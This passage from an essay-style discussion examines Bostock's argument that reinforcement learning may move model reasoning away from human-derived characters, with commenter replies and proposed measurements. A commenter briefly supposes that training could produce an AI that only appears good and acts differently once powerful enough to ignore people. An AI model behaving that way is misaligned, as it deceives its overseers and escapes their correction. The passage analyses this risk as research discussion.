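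Bostock also explains why the parts of the network that learned to predict people might lose influence. Suppose a model's reasoning is usually about as good as the writing of someone with an IQ of 160. By chance, some samples will match the work of someone at 200, and others only that of someone at 120. The parts that learned to predict people will contribute more to the weaker samples, because the training text includes many authors at 120 and practically none at 200. The better samples succeed more often, so training repeatedly shifts influence from those parts to newer ones.

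Suppose that human-derived parts of the network account for 80% of the weak samples and 40% of the strong ones. If training rewarded only the strong samples, the newer parts would get most of the credit. If human-derived parts accounted for 80% of both, training would leave the balance unchanged, however capable the model became. The argument therefore depends on the best reasoning coming from different parts of the network rather than from more accurate use of the same parts. Bostock offers no measurement of whether it does.

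One piece of indirect evidence is that reasoning models with fewer parameters can do better than GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released before its main line became reasoning models. Bostock treats the intelligence of a simulated person as one adjustable trait. On this view, raising it took models roughly as far as GPT-4.5, and reasoning models went further by doing something other than simulating a more intelligent person. But reasoning models also spend much more computation on each answer, and a human-like character with more time to think would improve too.

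### Traits that persist and superhuman characters in fiction

A commenter on the essay argues that the traits developers reinforce will mostly persist. Developers can alternate training for ability with training for character, so there is never a moment when the model realizes it is superintelligent and has to guess how a superintelligence would behave. In the commenter's view, rewarding correct mathematics strengthens mathematical intuitions and traits such as diligence, and weakens human habits such as getting distracted or believing what is convenient. The commenter doesn't expect better mathematical intuitions to give the model goals of its own, but worries that rewarding relentless focus could strengthen a character like the single-minded, dangerous AIs of fiction. The commenter also accepts that training could reinforce a character who only appears good and behaves differently once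 it has enough power to ignore people.

Bostock worries mainly about values. People's values change as they learn, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and code is so unlike human learning that an assistant with good values today might develop in a direction people wouldn't choose. Another reply points out that people who made themselves superintelligent would also have no example of a kind superintelligence to copy and would have to extend their values into unfamiliar territory. This makes the problem less specific to language models, but no easier. A character's traits could also persist in conversation while having little influence over the reasoning that solves hard problems, in which case watching how the assistant talks would reveal little about that reasoning.

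Other commenters argued that the training data does contain superintelligent characters, because fiction has many. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, for instance, feature vastly intelligent machines that are kind and funny. Marks and colleagues similarly recommend adding good AI role models to training data. One objection is that humans wrote these characters. A novelist can write that a machine has proved a great theorem, but can't include the proof without knowing one, so selecting that character wouldn't give a model the ability to prove it.

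Reinforcement learning weakens this objection, because the ability no longer has to come from the story. Training on proofs could teach the model mathematics while fiction influenced how it behaves towards people. The two would have to stay connected inside the network, which isn't guaranteed, because the parts that develop during training on proofs may have little connection to the parts that learned to predict how a novelist would write a kind machine.

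Researchers could measure some of this. Yue and colleagues found that base models assigned fairly high probabilities to the reasoning of their trained versions, which suggests that training had not yet made the reasoning of those 2025 models very unlike human text. Researchers could run the same test on the reasoning that OpenAI published for ten of its October problems, to see whether a model trained only on human text assigns it a much lower probability. Since any original proof contains surprising steps, they would also need to test new proofs by people. If AI reasoning became steadily less probable with further training, while comparable human proofs did not, that would support Bostock's argument.
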